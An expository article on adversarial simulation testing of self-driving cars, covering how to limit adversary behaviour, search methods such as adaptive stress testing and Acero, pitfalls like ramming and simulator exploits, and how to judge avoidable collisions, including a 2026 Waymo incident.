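Here ◇ means "at some moment in the interval", ∧ means "and", and T_c is the time of the collision. If the formula is true, the adversary cut in at less than the safe distance, and the collision does not count. Under two similar formulas, a collision also does not count if the adversary braked in front of the car at less than the safe distance, or accelerated behind it in the same lane.

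The 20-metre cut-in fails this test, so if the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, the software would discard the collision. But as long as the other driver keeps to 20 m/s, the self-driving car only has to slow by 5 m/s. Braking at about 0.9 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice, would leave a gap of 5 metres. The rule requires more room because it allows for the other driver braking to a standstill, so the software would excuse a car that cannot brake even gently. The result also depends on when the gap is measured, because the gap was 37.5 metres when the driver began to move across, which is more than the safe distance. As written, the formula about accelerating from behind also discards any collision in which the adversary accelerated behind the car at any earlier moment, whatever caused the crash.

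Humeniuk and colleagues built these limits into the adversary's reward. The adversary gained 30 points for a collision that met the rules and lost points for one that broke them, in proportion to the missing distance. They compared it with an earlier adversary that received the same reward for every collision, giving each method 4,000 tests on two simulated driving policies. The earlier adversary found fewer valid failures. It found fewer even than a genetic algorithm, which fixed the adversary's moves in advance and generated new candidates from the best so far. When they also varied the starting positions and speeds, they found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than with the rule-following adversary alone.

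About 200 distinct failures per policy fell into roughly 12 patterns, such as failing to brake for a slowing vehicle or changing lanes into a car alongside. So even an adversary that leaves plenty of room can expose real faults. But these policies were easy to make fail because they had only 8,000 steps of training, and each faced a single adversary on a two-lane road in a two-dimensional simulator.

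A limit based on self-preservation wrongly excludes people who misjudge the danger or do not care about it, such as a drunk driver or a child chasing a ball.

### What traffic law permits

Traffic rules can also be written in temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that did this for parts of the German road traffic regulations, including rules for motorways and junctions. Such formulas rely mainly on the operator "always", because a driver must obey a rule at every moment. But a law against endangering others when changing lanes may not specify a distance, in which case the engineer writing the formula has to decide whether, say, 20 metres is enough.

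*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) puts the rules into the attacker's reward instead. The rules are based on traffic law and on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving from Mobileye whose principles include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The attacker drove one car on a simulated three-lane motorway. In most situations, the attacker gained 1 point if the self-driving car was at fault for a crash and had not tried to avoid it, and half a point if the self-driving car was at fault but had tried. The attacker lost points if another car was at fault.

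With ten cars on the road, the self-driving car was at fault in 51 crashes in a million runs without the attacker and in 1,172 with it. In 1,076 of those 1,172, the self-driving car hit the attacker's car. The attacker sometimes broke the rules, because a penalty only discourages breaking them. Another car was at fault in at least 657 further crashes.

In 504 of the 1,172 crashes, both cars were moving into the middle lane at once, the self-driving car from the left. Zhang and colleagues regarded the blame as shared but put most of it on the car from the left, citing Chinese traffic law. In a country with a different rule, the attacker might bear most of the blame for these crashes, which make up 43% of the recorded failures.

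They also judged fault from a single moment just before impact. If neither car was on a lane marking at that moment, they blamed the rear car. The 20-metre cut-in therefore passes their test if the driver has finished changing lanes by then, and a far more reckless cut-in may pass too.

Requiring the car to withstand only legal behaviour would exclude some of the most common dangers in traffic, such as drivers running red lights and pedestrians crossing against the signal. It would still include some hostile behaviour, since a person can obstruct a car by walking back and forth over a zebra crossing without necessarily breaking a traffic rule.

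### What people are likely to do

A behaviour model, fitted to recorded traffic, gives the probability p(a | s) that a person in situation s makes the movement a. The probabilities of successive movements multiply, so their logarithms add, and a likelihood limit for a manoeuvre of n steps can take this form:

log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ) ≥ c

A lower threshold c allows rarer manoeuvres. A manoeuvre's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a fixed threshold is stricter for long manoeuvres than for short ones unless engineers average over the steps.

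Whether the 20-metre cut-in passes depends on the threshold and on the recordings. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from an American motorway and from a junction. Calibrating a standard traffic formula on such data gave a desired speed of only 10 m/s for the drivers. A model fitted to traffic that slow might assign a low probability to a cut-in at 25 m/s merely because the data contained few like it.

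Hao and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the recorded drivers, while a second network tried to tell its driving from theirs. They then rewarded an adversary for approaching and hitting the tested car. Instead of setting a threshold, they added a small bonus for actions close to those of the imitation network. In 2,000 simulations, the adversary hit the tested car in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent without the bonus. With the bonus, its collisions no longer included types that Hao and colleagues considered unnatural, such as cars reversing into each other.

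The bonus brought the adversary's accelerations closer to those of normal simulated traffic, but they still went well outside the normal range. Normal accelerations ranged from −3.09 to 2.08 m/s², while the adversary's ranged from −6.69 to 10.58 without the bonus and from −4.94 to 6.25 with it. An acceleration of 6.25 m/s² takes a car from standstill to 100 km/h in under 4.5 seconds. The adversary also steered by up to 1.64 radians, or 94 degrees, which no ordinary car can do if that is the angle of the front wheels. Hao and colleagues had placed no hard limits on the adversary's actions, and the bonus was worth at most 0.02 points per step, while getting closer to the tested car could earn up to 1. Engineers who use a likelihood term therefore still need hard physical limits on acceleration and steering.

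### What the standards call foreseeable

Two international standards aim to specify which behaviour a developer must consider. One is IEEE 2846, from the engineering association IEEE. In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The draft covers seven common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each situation and type of road user, it lists the quantities the developer must limit, including speed, acceleration, braking and heading.

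One of these situations is driving next to another road user. Its first condition is v_lat(t) ≤ v_max, meaning that the neighbour's lateral speed never exceeds an assumed maximum. The draft does not give a value for v_max. If a developer sets it at 1.5 m/s, the car must be ready for a neighbour who drifts across at 1 m/s but need not be ready for one who swerves at 3 m/s. The situations also include people who break the rules, such as a pedestrian who crosses against the signal or a driver who ignores someone else's right of way, so behaviour can be illegal and still count as foreseeable under IEEE 2846.

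Small differences in the assumed values have large effects on the safe distance. IEEE cites a German regulation that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², above the 6 m/s² that Kuutti and colleagues allowed their lead car. If the driver cutting in can brake at 10 m/s² and the self-driving car at 5 m/s², the safe distance rises from 32.5 metres to 52.5 metres. If both can brake at 10 m/s², it falls to about 21 metres.

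Published pedestrian speeds vary even more. IEEE's examples include averages of 1.5 to 1.93 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers, and one figure of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. If the limit were 1.93 m/s, the car would not have to expect the woman to run at 3 m/s, but a limit of 12.4 m/s would require it to expect her to cover 15 metres in the 1.25 seconds before it needs to brake.

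The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and, according to IEEE's working group page, does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. When road users act on the scene, leaving out prediction errors is the more serious gap.

IEEE lists the 2022 version as active. According to IEEE's status report (2026), an amendment, 2846a, adds situations and types of road user. The approved draft was on sale in May 2026, with formal publication planned for the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, which appeared in April 2025, explains how to choose values for the limits. Companies that build these cars help decide which behaviour the cars must handle, since Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia are among the eight companies with a vote in the working group.

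ISO 34502, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022, starts from scenarios instead. It grew out of work by Japanese car makers, and Humeniuk and colleagues were still using the 2022 edition in 2026. According to Reimann and colleagues, the standard builds critical scenarios by combining disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control. For motorway traffic, it combines three kinds of road section, two actions by the tested car (keeping its lane or changing it) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or slowing down), which makes 24 scenarios. In these, the car should avoid a collision or, if it cannot, reduce the harm. A newer standard, ISO 34505 (*Road vehicles*, 2025), covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

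The motorway scenarios in ISO 34502 assume that all vehicles behave reasonably, which rules out reversing and U-turns, but they do include dangerous cut-ins. Reimann and colleagues translated the scenarios into temporal logic and used the RSS safe distance to define danger, so their software detects when another vehicle comes too close. Humeniuk and colleagues also started from ISO 34502, but they use a safe distance to discard collisions in which the other vehicle cut in too close. Their test is therefore probably less demanding of the car than the standard.

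### When somebody chooses the unlikely act

The case for limiting tests to likely behaviour is that testing time is finite and developers should spend it on situations their cars will meet. Hao and colleagues argue that unnatural scenarios make tests ineffective and safety reports misleading. A car tuned to survive such scenarios might also brake for dangers that never come. This argument is strong for accidents and ordinary carelessness.

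It is much weaker for people who want the car to fail. A behaviour model estimates how often people do something in recorded traffic, while a hostile person chooses an act because it works. Suppose that ordinary drivers perform a certain manoeuvre with probability p, that a fraction q of drivers are hostile, and that these choose it with probability h. The overall probability is:

P = (1 − q) · p + q · h

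If p is one in a million, q is one in 10,000 and h is one half, P is about 51 in a million, and almost all of it comes from hostile drivers. A model fitted to ordinary traffic would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50. A frozen policy makes this worse, because a trick that works on one car will probably work on others with the same software, and h can rise as word spreads.

Dropping every limit would mean testing against the lorry that rams the car from behind again. Hostile people still have physical limits, and most want to avoid injury and arrest, so a limit based on self-preservation describes them better than one based on likelihood. This limit needs to be looser than the rule in *Dynasto*, which would exclude a driver who cuts in at 20 metres and knows that he is fairly safe. Developers can then test ordinary behaviour under the likelihood limit and hostile behaviour under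 the self-preservation limit, and report the two results separately. Gleave and colleagues' experiments showed that random strange behaviour is a poor substitute for a hostile opponent.

IEEE's definition of foreseeable behaviour can include a new way of provoking robotaxis. Such behaviour has no measurable rate until people start doing it, but the definition also covers behaviour with a credible rate, and a developer who has found the weakness in simulation has good reason to think somebody else will find it too.

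## Searching for behaviour that makes the car fail

Once developers have decided what other road users may do, they need to find out whether any of that behaviour makes the car fail. Random trials are rarely enough, because ordinary traffic seldom causes the failures that a hostile driver can, as Zhang and colleagues showed in a motorway simulation. A search looks for these failures directly, using the result of each trial to choose the next.

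### Folding the car into the simulator

The developer first freezes the car's driving policy, so that every failure belongs to one version of the software. The car then becomes part of the simulated environment, and only the adversary learns. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise prove in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if everyone outside one group follows a fixed policy, only that group's choices still need to be learned. The method therefore also works for several hostile road users acting together.

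Next, the developer sets the adversary's reward. Suppose the adversary controls the woman by the van and earns 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise. Until the first collision, every attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm gets the same signal from a near miss as from a walk in the wrong direction. Most designs therefore also reward near misses.

Temporal logic offers a general way to measure how close a run came to breaking a rule. A formula expressing the rule is either true or false for a run, but its *robustness* is a number, positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule "the gap always stays above 1 metre", the robustness of a run is its smallest gap minus 1 metre. A run with a smallest gap of 4 metres scores 3, and one with a smallest gap of 1.2 metres scores 0.2. Neither broke the rule, but the second is the better place to continue the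 search because it came closer to breaking it.

During training, the adversary repeats the scene thousands or millions of times. The developer then replays each failure by running the recorded movements in the simulator again. If a failure does not recur, chance or a fault in the simulator probably contributed to it. The developer then groups similar failures and looks for the cause of each group, since hundreds of crashes may come from a few faults.

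### The likeliest way to be hit on a crossing

An adversary rewarded only for collisions and near misses might make the woman sprint diagonally at the car. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most probable failure, which is the run with the highest log-likelihood, log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ), among all runs that end in a failure. A likelihood limit compares this same sum with a threshold. Researchers first used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends it for finding failures in simulation without simplifying the scenario.

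Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their adversary received this reward at each step:

r = 0, if the car has hit a pedestrian
r = −10,000 − 1,000 · d, if time has run out without a collision
r = −log(1 + M), at every other step

Here d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian when time runs out. M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a movement is from the expected one in units of standard deviation. Koren and colleagues assumed that, on average, a pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, so M grows as she speeds up, slows down or turns. In practice, any collision scores better than any miss, so the adversary first learns to cause a collision and then searches for a way to cause it with movements closer to the expected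 ones.

The last line of the reward stands in for the log-likelihood. Koren and colleagues gave the pedestrian's movements a normal distribution, for which the true log-likelihood of a step is a constant minus M²/2. Both formulas rank single movements in the same order, but they can rank whole walks differently. A single lurch with M = 10 lowers the reward by 2.4, while ten small corrections with M = 1 lower it by 6.9 in total. The lurch lowers the true log-likelihood by 50, and the corrections lower it by 5. The search can therefore select a walk with one violent movement even where its own model of pedestrians makes that walk far less likely.

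The car in this study followed a simple formula rather than a learned policy. It aimed for 11 metres per second (25 miles per hour) and treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of her position and speed. People in the street cannot choose those errors, so a developer interested in hostile pedestrians should remove the adversary's control over them. That control made little difference here, because large measurement errors were unlikely under the model and the best solutions hardly used them.

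Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search tries out branching sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the moves. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scene | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: score |
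|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search needed, which is true of the first and third scenes, but in the second it needed 43 per cent. Tree search also lost many points to tiny measurement errors that it could not reduce to zero. Even without those errors, the collisions it found were less likely than those found by reinforcement learning in every scene.

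The second scene produced the most useful result. The pedestrian did little more than walk across at her normal pace, and the car hit her because its formula left out people who were not yet in the road. Making the car track people beyond the kerb would fix this. In the other two scenes, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. Searching for the most likely collision helped in the second scene because a car that hits somebody walking normally probably has a fault. It did not help in the other two, where even the most likely collision the search found required odd behaviour.

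### An attacking car that obeys the law

A hostile driver may use a rare manoeuvre, but he still wants to protect his own car and licence. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents Acero, a search tool that models this kind of driver. Acero controls one car near the self-driving car and tries to make the self-driving car break a safety rule.

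Acero places seven constraints on the attacking car. It must obey traffic signals and signs and must not drive on the wrong side of the road. It must not brake and accelerate at the same time, and it may use at most 60 per cent of full throttle, braking or steering, so it cannot slam on the brakes. It must not crash into anyone, and it must keep a safe distance both when following another vehicle and when changing lanes.

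Acero uses a guided local search. At each step, it divides the area that the attacking car can reach into a grid and simulates commands that lead to different cells. It discards commands that break a constraint and keeps the one that brings the self-driving car closest to breaking its rule. It then rewinds the simulator, carries out the chosen command and starts again, trying only commands that change the cars' relative position in the direction that has just worked. For rules about collisions, Acero measures closeness as the time left before impact at current speeds, minus the time the car or its driver needs to react and stop.

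Song and colleagues tested two open-source programs in the CARLA simulator. They checked whether openpilot, a level 2 driver-assistance system, stayed in its lane and followed other cars safely. They checked whether Autoware, a level 4 system, kept out of forbidden areas and reacted properly to stationary obstacles, vehicles cutting in, oncoming vehicles, and pedestrians or cyclists. They tested each of these seven rules 500 times with only the necessary road users, and another 500 times with extra traffic and varied weather.

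In these 7,000 tests, Acero caused 341 violations (4.87 per cent of tests), 219 by openpilot and 122 by Autoware. The self-driving car hit another vehicle in 57.8 per cent of the violations, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5 per cent, and an object such as a road sign in 7 per cent. In the remaining 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

The violations fell into 28 groups of similar attacking paths, and Song and colleagues examined the driving logs to find the causes:

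| Cause | openpilot groups | Autoware groups |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking car blocked the view | 7 | 6 |
| The perception software made an error | 6 | 4 |
| The planning software made an error | 0 | 5 |

In one openpilot run, the attacking car briefly hid a bend in the road, and openpilot, which uses only a short history of camera images, drove straight on into a wall. Song and colleagues note that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier and remembered it. In an Autoware run, the attacking car began to turn as it passed a parked police car. Autoware transferred the predicted turn to the police car, planned as if that car would move out of the way, and hit it. Some of the planning errors came from a setting rather than the program's logic. By default, Autoware skipped a step that slows the car for obstacles. When Song and colleagues turned this step on, the same manoeuvre no longer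 caused a crash.

So accurate sensor data does not guarantee a correct description of the street. The perception software lost track of vehicles or misjudged their paths in 10 of the 28 groups, even though nobody had tampered with the data. More cameras would probably help with blocked views, the most common cause, but they would help less with the police car, which Autoware had already detected and labelled correctly.

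The attacks usually failed when the commands or the weather changed. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each group ten times, adding a random error of up to 5 per cent to every command. The replays succeeded 25 per cent of the time for openpilot and 27 per cent for Autoware. Across 14 kinds of simulated weather, the attacks worked in 37 per cent of conditions for openpilot and 23 per cent for Autoware. Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver could still carry out such attacks. A person repeating a memorised manoeuvre would probably make errors larger than 5 per cent, which lowers the chance of success, but a person can also watch the car and adjust, unlike a replay.

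These results apply to openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0, which newer versions have long since replaced. None of the simulators provided automatic emergency braking, a separate system in many real cars that might have prevented some of the crashes. Because of the danger, Song and colleagues did not test on a track. They cite a 2020 video from a real road in which another vehicle overtakes a Tesla on Autopilot and the Tesla steers off the road, forcing its driver to intervene. The video shows that ordinary aggressive driving can cause such a failure, but one recording is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

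### What different searches need

All of these methods need a running copy of the software, but not the driving policy's weights. Anyone can download openpilot or Autoware and test them at home. Waymo's software is not public, so Waymo can search it far more thoroughly than an outsider who only encounters its cars on the street.

Acero needs only modest computing power. One test took about four minutes with openpilot and nine with Autoware, so all 7,000 tests would take about 37 days on one machine, or 12 days on the three desktop computers that Song and colleagues used.

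Song and colleagues also tried the search without guidance, letting the attacking car choose any commands that met the constraints, regardless of their effect. This caused 16 violations in 700 tests, or 2.3 per cent, although they give 1.4 per cent and conclude that guidance finds 3.5 times as many. But an unguided attack on openpilot took about 4 seconds to generate, compared with 243 seconds for a guided one. Including start-up time, about 20 unguided tests take as long as one guided test, so the unguided search would probably have found more violations per hour on openpilot. Autoware takes more than five minutes to start, so the guided search probably still finds more per hour there. Comparisons between search methods should therefore give each the same computing time rather than the same number of tests.

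*Fuzzing* comes from software security, where testers feed a program many altered inputs and keep those that bring it closer to failing. AV-Fuzzer alters the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles in this way, and PlanFuzz uses fuzzing to find needless stops. AV-Fuzzer works with whole manoeuvres, such as changing to the right lane, so it has fewer possibilities to try, but it cannot find failures that depend on fine steering within a lane. Song and colleagues found that AV-Fuzzer could reproduce 7 of Acero's 28 groups. It missed the others partly because it supports only two of the seven rules.

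Other methods treat the complete manoeuvre as a list of numbers to optimise. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, attacked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Four cars drove in a line in CARLA, with the attacker in front and no room to change lanes. The attacker tried to make the cars behind crash into each other without being hit itself:

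F (unsafe gap between two followers) ∧ G (safe gap behind the attacker)

F means "at some moment" and G means "at every moment". The search chose the attacker's throttle or braking at widely spaced points and joined them with a smooth curve, so it had only a few numbers to find.

They compared two optimisers. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the manoeuvre and uses it to choose the next manoeuvre to try. The cross-entropy method draws manoeuvres at random and shifts the distribution towards those that scored well. Both found many crashes, though the cars followed very closely. Even the longest distance tested, 15 metres, is only 0.75 seconds of driving at 20 m/s, whereas Kuutti and colleagues' policies aimed for 2 seconds. Attacks succeeded least often at distances of 11 metres or more, which suggests that keeping a longer distance is a simple defence.

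The newest approach starts from a model of ordinary traffic and steers it towards a crash. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, call their version E². It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps until plausible paths for all the vehicles remain. At each step t, E² adds a push, u, towards a collision. The expected cost of all the pushes is:

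KL(p_u ‖ p_0) = E [ ∫ ½ ‖u(t) / g(t)‖² dt ]

The left side measures how far the steered traffic, p_u, departs from the model's ordinary traffic, p_0. On the right, g(t) is the amount of randomness in the model at step t, so the penalty for a given push is largest where g(t) is smallest. This penalty serves the same purpose as the log-likelihood in adaptive stress testing, but it covers the paths of all vehicles together.

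E² steers only a few vehicles. To choose them, it simulates the scene once without interference and picks out vehicles that repeatedly come close to others. It then uses a small language model to discard unsuitable candidates, such as parked cars that block nothing. Steering the selected vehicles caused collisions in 54 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

On scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, the tested car collided in 60 per cent of runs with E² and in 51 per cent with the strongest earlier method. A vehicle left the road in 0.14 per cent of E²'s runs and 3.31 per cent of the earlier method's. On nuPlan, the collision rate was 79 per cent with E², which was not retrained, and 57 per cent with the one earlier method tested there. However, Guo and colleagues count every collision, whether or not the tested car could have avoided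 it.

They also ran E² against three driving policies. A rule-based planner and the intelligent driver model each collided in 51 per cent of runs, mostly at low speed. A partly learned policy called BITS collided in 26 per cent, but at an average relative speed of almost 20 m/s. These percentages could come from as few as 35 runs per policy, so the differences are rough. Still, they show why policies can't be ranked by the number of failures alone.

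The table compares what the main methods need.

| Method | How it finds the next attempt | What it needs besides the car's software | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Koren and colleagues) | Trains a policy for the pedestrians | A simulator, the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, and a pedestrian model | 0.8 to 1 million steps per scene |
| Tree search (Koren and colleagues) | Extends promising sequences of moves | A simulator that can repeat a run exactly, and a pedestrian model | 1.85 million to 1.61 billion steps per scene |
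| Guided local search (Song and colleagues) | Keeps the best of several nearby commands | The car's position and speed, and a simulator that can rewind | 4 to 9 minutes per test |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues) | Models the score of whole manoeuvres | A simulator and a score for each run | 100 runs per combination of settings |
| Steered traffic model (Guo and colleagues) | Pushes generated traffic towards a collision | A simulator and a model trained on recorded traffic | No running time given |

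Reinforcement learning can produce an adversary that reacts to what the car does, an advantage the effort figures do not measure. Acero and the two optimisers instead produce a fixed series of commands for one starting position. A reactive adversary is more like a person in the street, and the developer can reuse it in new scenes or when retraining the car. Steering a traffic model suits developers who already have a lot of recorded driving and want several vehicles to behave plausibly at once.

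### Adversaries that stay out of the car's business

Most of these searches place the adversary beside the car or in its path. Peng and colleagues trained adversaries that take no part in the victim's task and influence the victim only through their shared surroundings. In the strategy game StarCraft II, they added neutral soldiers to battles between two sides, which cut the victims' win rate from at least 95 per cent to at most 10 per cent.

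They repeated this in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. On a motorway with three victims, three adversaries and two other vehicles, the victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent. At a junction with one victim, three adversaries and two other vehicles, it fell from 72 to 28 per cent.

A bystander cannot see the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the adversaries for two visible kinds of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task, and weighted them by hand. They also assumed that bystanders observe only part of the scene and learn at the end of a run whether the victim succeeded. A second network used these partial observations to estimate how much each step had contributed to the result. In one StarCraft II battle, this cut the training needed from 18 million games to 2 million.

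Some of the lost successes in the driving results may be cars that arrived late rather than crashed, because the reward includes delay. The reward also has no term for the adversaries' own safety, so it does not discourage them from crashing. The term "neutral" is less meaningful on a motorway than in a battle, because three of the eight vehicles sharing the lanes were adversaries.

Other work does support the idea of indirect influence, though. Song and colleagues found that some attacks worked only when certain other road users were present, and E² builds chains in which a distant vehicle affects a nearer one, which then affects the tested car. A developer who searches with a single adversary next to the car may miss such failures.

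### Ramming, repetition and simulator faults

An adversary can earn its reward without the developer learning much about the car. The simplest way is to ram the car, as in Behzadan and Munir's simulation. When Song and colleagues removed Acero's constraints, the attacking car hit the self-driving car 24 times in tests of following and 27 times in tests of cutting in.

Adaptive stress testing can also find failures that are not the car's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier pedestrian-crossing study and found that the car had done nothing wrong in the most common type of failure. In one example, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. A developer can spot such cases by checking who moved into whom and whether the car was already braking or stationary.

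Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car's response had been improper under Mobileye's RSS rules for more than a set fraction of the run. Every failure the search then found included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In their example of a better failure, however, the car failed to stop because of errors in its sensor readings. The search had chosen those errors, so we can learn little from this failure about what a pedestrian could do.

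The self-preservation rule in Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' formula prevents ramming in a different way, by counting a crash involving the attacker as a failed attack. When the cars followed only 2 to 4 metres apart and the attacker used the simplest braking pattern, nearly every attempt ended with the car behind hitting the attacker. A developer who counted only successful attacks might wrongly conclude that such short distances are safe.

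Repetition is harder to notice, since a long list of failures looks like progress. In another test by Corso and colleagues, two cars approached a crossing with two pedestrians. The search kept finding the same event, in which the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. Corso and colleagues added a bonus for a failure whose path τ differed from the best m failures already found:

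bonus = (γ / m) · [D(τ, τ₁) + … + D(τ, τ_m)]

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, and γ sets how much weight the reward gives to variety. With the two changes to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

Grouping the failures afterwards also reveals repetition. In one set of Acero's tests, 78 violations by openpilot formed only four groups. If further tests add violations but no new groups, the search is probably repeating itself. But the groups are based on the attacker's path, so they don't necessarily correspond to separate faults in the software. Two very different paths can exploit the same fault, and fixing it would remove both groups.

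A search can also exploit errors in the simulator, as Hao and colleagues' adversary did with its impossible steering, and this can inflate results. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of E² that keeps traffic physically plausible, the collision rate rose from 51 to 88 per cent, but the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road also rose, from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. Impossible accelerations and vehicles off the road can warn that a search is exploiting such errors.

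Acero's rewinding could have caused a less visible fault, because returning the vehicles to their earlier positions does not erase the driving software's memory of recent camera images. The software may then react to events that, after the rewind, never happened. Song and colleagues avoided this by restarting the scene and repeating all earlier commands each time, which made every test much slower. If a failure disappears when the developer replays it from a clean start, leftover memory of this kind may have caused it.

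### When the search finds nothing

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues distinguish between *verification* and *falsification*. Verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule for every allowed input and starting position, but the methods scale poorly to large systems. Falsification is a search for one case in which the system breaks the rule. Finding such a case proves that the system can fail, but finding none doesn't prove that it always obeys the rule, because the search may have missed a failure.

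In Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' tests, the number of crashes found depended heavily on the search method, even with the same software under attack and the same number of attempts. When the attack began with the cars at a standstill, Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 crashes and the cross-entropy method found 369. When it began at a steady speed, Bayesian optimisation found 1,840 and the cross-entropy method found 869. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues believe that 100 attempts per combination of settings were too few for the cross-entropy method. A developer who had used only this method could have thought the controller much safer than it was. Kuutti and colleagues' adversaries also missed failures.

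When a search finds no new failures, developers can make that result more informative by running several kinds of search, increasing the computing time until new groups of failures stop appearing, and checking that the same search finds a known fault in an older version of the software. If it misses the known fault, finding no new ones is weak evidence that none exist.

Acero never made Autoware enter a forbidden area, such as a one-way street, in 1,000 tests. If each test is an independent trial, this suggests that the same search, started from similar positions, would succeed less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. That limit doesn't apply to a different search or a more patient attacker. Song and colleagues also found that Autoware plans its route before it sets off and changes it only when somebody enters a new destination, so another driver has little chance of diverting it. This explanation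 is better evidence than the failed attacks, and a developer can check it by reading the code.

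## Deciding which failures count against the car

Because an adversary can ram any car, a raw count of collisions is a poor measure of how well the car drives. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on the nuScenes city scenes. An earlier method, STRIVE, produced about 410 collisions, of which a careful driver would have avoided only 30 by braking. The paper's own method, CARS, produced 408, of which a careful driver would have avoided 362 by braking.

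### Comparing the car with a reference driver

Developers can sort collisions by working out what another driver would have done in the car's place. A collision is *avoidable* if a stated reference driver, in the same situation, would have prevented it. The reference driver is a formula, with a fixed reaction time, a maximum braking rate and a rule for recognising danger. Xiao and colleagues count a collision against the car if

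C(car, adversary's path) = 1 and C(reference driver, adversary's path) = 0

C equals 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The software runs the scene with the car and stores the adversary's path. It then runs the scene again with the reference driver in control and the adversary repeating the same path.

According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), safety assessments assume that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, so engineers need a model of that driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, sets its requirements this way.

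Avoidability differs from legal fault, although Xiao and colleagues call their result "responsibility". Suppose a driver runs a red light and a self-driving car, with a clear view and plenty of room to stop, drives into him. He broke the law, but the collision was avoidable and the developer should fix the car. A speeding car may be legally at fault for hitting a pedestrian even if no driver could have avoided hitting her once she stepped out. Legal standards matter when a developer argues that a car is acceptably safe, but they are a poor way to decide which collisions reveal faults in its software.

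### A pedestrian 12 metres ahead

Suppose the woman by the van steps out when the car is only 12 metres away. The reference driver reacts after τ = 0.5 seconds and brakes at b = 7 m/s². From speed v, this driver needs a distance of

d = v · τ + v² / 2b

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the car travels 5.6 metres during the reaction time and 8.8 metres while braking, about 14.4 metres in all. The reference driver therefore hits her at about 21 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car stops in about 9.1 metres, with almost 3 metres to spare.

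So at 40 km/h the collision is unavoidable once she steps out. But the reference driver could have stopped in time from any speed up to about 36 km/h, and slowing from 40 to 36 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes little more than half a second. If the car had good reason to slow down as it approached the van, the collision was avoidable and should count as a failure.

### Where the clock should start

The same issue arose on a real street in January 2026, when a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV (Education Week, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would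 have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that the child had minor injuries and that Waymo's comparison is hard to verify because the company had released no video.

Waymo's comparison begins when the child emerges. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also considering how the car behaved before then. According to The Washington Times (2026), it is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the drop-off hours and the presence of young pedestrians.

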